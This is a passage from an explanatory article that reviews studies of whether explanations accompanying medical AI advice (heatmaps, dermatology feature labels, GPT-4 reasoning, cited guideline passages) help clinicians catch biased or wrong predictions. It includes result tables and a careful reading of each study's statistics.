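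The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. The explanations were heatmaps, a type of saliency map, laid over the X-ray. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as bones whose low density is a sign of old age. Jabbour and her colleagues expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the advice.

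| Advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline for all clinicians) | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The clinicians mostly went along with the biased advice. Their accuracy fell largely because they diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have.

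If everyone completed every case, each group made just over 2,000 judgements with biased advice. If these judgements were independent, the margin of error for each change from baseline would be roughly 2.5 to 3 points either way. The true margins are wider because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. The harm from biased advice is far too large to be chance, but the benefit of unexplained standard advice is only slightly larger than the estimated margin.

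The benefit of the heatmaps is even less certain. Healthcare Dive reports that they recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. By the same rough calculation, they might have recovered about five points or none at all. Their 1.5-point advantage with the standard model could also be due to chance.

If the figures are taken at face value, the AI without heatmaps lowers overall accuracy when 11.3q is greater than 2.9(1 − q), where q is the share of patients for whom the advice is biased. This happens once q passes about 20%. With heatmaps, the limit is about 33%. But if nearly all the biased advice concerned patients over 80, accuracy for them could fall even while overall accuracy rose.

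The heatmaps may have failed partly because they left clinicians too much to work out. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a rib has to realise that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density reflects age, and that the model is using age as a shortcut. A line of text reading "high risk because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to question. The researchers thought text might work better than images. Their result is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to expose bias, but weaker evidence against the list of key variables that the FDA recommends.

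Nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to look for bias in the heatmaps.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

A heatmap shows where a network found something important but does not identify what it found. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues therefore had dermatologists annotate images of melanomas and harmless moles with the features that justified each diagnosis. They used these annotations to train a system that names the features it detects, in the terms dermatologists use, and marks where they are. Compared with AI without explanations, the system's explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The researchers also measured accuracy, but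 in their abstract they do not claim a significant increase in it.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested accuracy again and tracked dermatologists' eyes, because an earlier study had found that clinicians mostly ignored the explanations. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with AI alone (95% confidence interval 77.0–82.6%) and 82.7% with AI and explanations (80.3–85.0%). The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

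The dermatologists first diagnosed the images using AI without explanations, then saw the same images with explanations. Some of them may have improved because they had a second look. A comparison group that used the AI without explanations both times would have shown how much the second look helped.

The eye-tracking results were more encouraging. The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI or when a lesion was complex, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. Disagreement seems to have made the dermatologists look harder, which suggests they were still checking the AI's output.

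Other studies have added saliency maps to AI advice on scans. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which the maps made radiologists more accurate at finding lung lesions. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes another in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with AI, then with AI and a saliency map. The table shows how adding an explanation to AI advice changed the results in each experiment.

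| Experiment | Type of explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard AI | Heatmap | +1.5 points |
| Respiratory failure, biased AI | Heatmap | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Melanoma | Named features, marked on the image | +2.8 points |
| Brain scans | Saliency map | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Lung lesions | Saliency map | +4.7 points |

All the changes are positive, but most are small. On the brain scans, AI advice alone raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it only to 88.5%, about seven more correct readings out of 875 than with advice alone.

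In the lung lesion study, radiologists came closer to calibrated trust, as those with maps were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The task may have helped, because a map of a supposed lesion shows the radiologist exactly where to check, as PAPNET's photographs did for screeners. Respiratory failure seldom has such an obvious spot to examine.

### Explanations written by a language model

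Language models can give their reasons in sentences, so clinicians don't have to interpret a bright patch on an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI, and each of the others had advice from GPT-4 in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

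| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes.

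Their figures on agreement make this doubtful. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw only the diagnosis and a few accompanying words did so 25.0% of the time when those words were correct and 30.6% when they were not. So seeing the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, 94.0% of the radiologists who read that reasoning still gave the same diagnosis. Some probably knew the answer already, but the faulty reasoning clearly led few of them to reject the diagnosis.

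Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra correct case could raise a radiologist's score by up to five points. The reasoning group still scored higher after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That comparison excluded some of the cases where the advice mattered most, so it does not rule out a benefit.

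The list of five did poorly, although the FDA's 2022 guidance had favoured lists over single answers. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, radiologists who saw a list gave that answer between 63% and 80% of the time, more than twice as often as those who saw a single answer. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the wrong answers at the top of its lists may have been more tempting. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

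### Advice with sources attached

A language model can also cite sources, such as a clinical guideline, for the doctor to check. This comes close to letting a professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, in the sense used in American law. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this approach with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds.

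Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse.

By two measures, the physicians were far from following CORA blindly. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 cases where the physician had started with a wrong answer, and the physician switched to its answer in 110 of those 171, an adoption rate of 64.3%. It was wrong in 48 cases where the physician had started with the right answer, and the physician kept that answer in 31 of them, a resistance rate of 64.6%.

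The rates changed sharply with the physicians' opinion of the citations.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but its citations looked convincing, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers point out that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. But a physician could easily mistake a passage for support if it discussed the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

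These 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for resistance runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated the passages more favourably for that reason. But the physicians could review the basis of the advice. They saw the passages with the relevant sentences highlighted and had to rate each passage before giving a final answer.

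The experiment also included a standard remedy for automation bias. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* recommends "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people to make them think, for instance by having them wait thirty seconds or commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. CORA's users always committed to an answer first. This may have helped them, but it did not stop them from abandoning correct answers when the citations looked good. Training is another obvious remedy, since few of Jabbour's clinicians knew about bias, but Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which faulty advice from a language model made clinicians less accurate even though they had been trained in AI.

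The average gain is hard to interpret. The counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians who copied every answer would have scored higher than the 82.6% they achieved using their judgement, but they would also have accepted all its mistakes. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might conclude that its doctors should stop checking CORA's answers, which would leave patients unprotected when the system was wrong.

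### Trust without accuracy

Developers often ask clinicians whether they trust a system or find its explanations helpful, because this is much cheaper than testing whether it improves their diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a study in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. These ratings cannot show whether the heatmaps would improve diagnoses, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study gained little from theirs.

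An explanation can win trust without containing any information. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports that people in a study by Eiband and colleagues said they trusted a system about as much with "placebic" explanations, which gave no insight into the recommendation, as with genuine ones. Chanda and colleagues describe a similar result for citations, which increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had chosen them at random. The participants in the citation study were not experts, and a doctor might notice an irrelevant citation.

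Distrusting a model's advice does not guarantee good judgement either. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes research in which experts had a lower opinion of a model's advice than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

Clinicians' opinions can also fail to reflect a real difference in accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists considered the different forms of GPT-4's advice about equally helpful, although those who saw its reasoning were 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list.

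### From written cases to patients

These experiments used images, written cases and exam questions, which leave out much of what happens on a ward. Most participants could take their time, whereas a doctor with ten patients waiting might not look at a heatmap, or might accept the advice to save time. Mistakes in an experiment also harm nobody. In practice, fear of harming a patient could make doctors check more carefully, or make them reluctant to overrule a machine and have to justify that decision later.

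Repeated use may matter even more. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw six AI predictions, and three were biased. That is a far higher share than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. A doctor who has seen a system give good advice 200 times in a row may no longer be reading its explanations when it makes a serious mistake. But experience may also teach a doctor that the system does badly with certain patients, such as the very old. A single session of six or twenty cases cannot show which effect is stronger.

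Simulations are a little closer to practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, examining a mannequin while an experimenter played the nurse. They then prescribed fluids and drugs for the next hour. Researchers can give physicians unsafe advice in a simulation, which would be unethical with real patients.

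Researchers can also test whether clinicians pay attention to an explanation by corrupting it and leaving the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a study that did this for ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose, so that the explanation attributed the dose to the wrong facts about the patient. If clinicians respond to the shuffled reasons as they do to the real ones, the explanation is not helping them judge the dose.

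A trial in real care could isolate the effect of an explanation by giving two groups of clinicians the same advice and explaining it to only one group. Trials that compare AI with no AI cannot do this. In the MASAI trial, the radiologists in the AI group had both the risk scores and the marks on the image, so the trial did not measure the effect of the marks alone. Spitzer and colleagues left field experiments to future research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* considered eight studies least prone to bias, including some of systems in clinical use. The other 43 or so studies it assessed had a higher risk of misleading results.

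Size is one obstacle to such a trial. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 2.3 points more accurate when the system gives bad advice, as the heatmaps may have done. Researchers would need about 7,000 cases of bad advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. If the system gives bad advice on one patient in ten, the trial would need 70,000 patients per group, or 140,000 in all, which is more than MASAI enrolled. Detecting an improvement of ten points with the same probability would take fewer than 8,000 patients in all.
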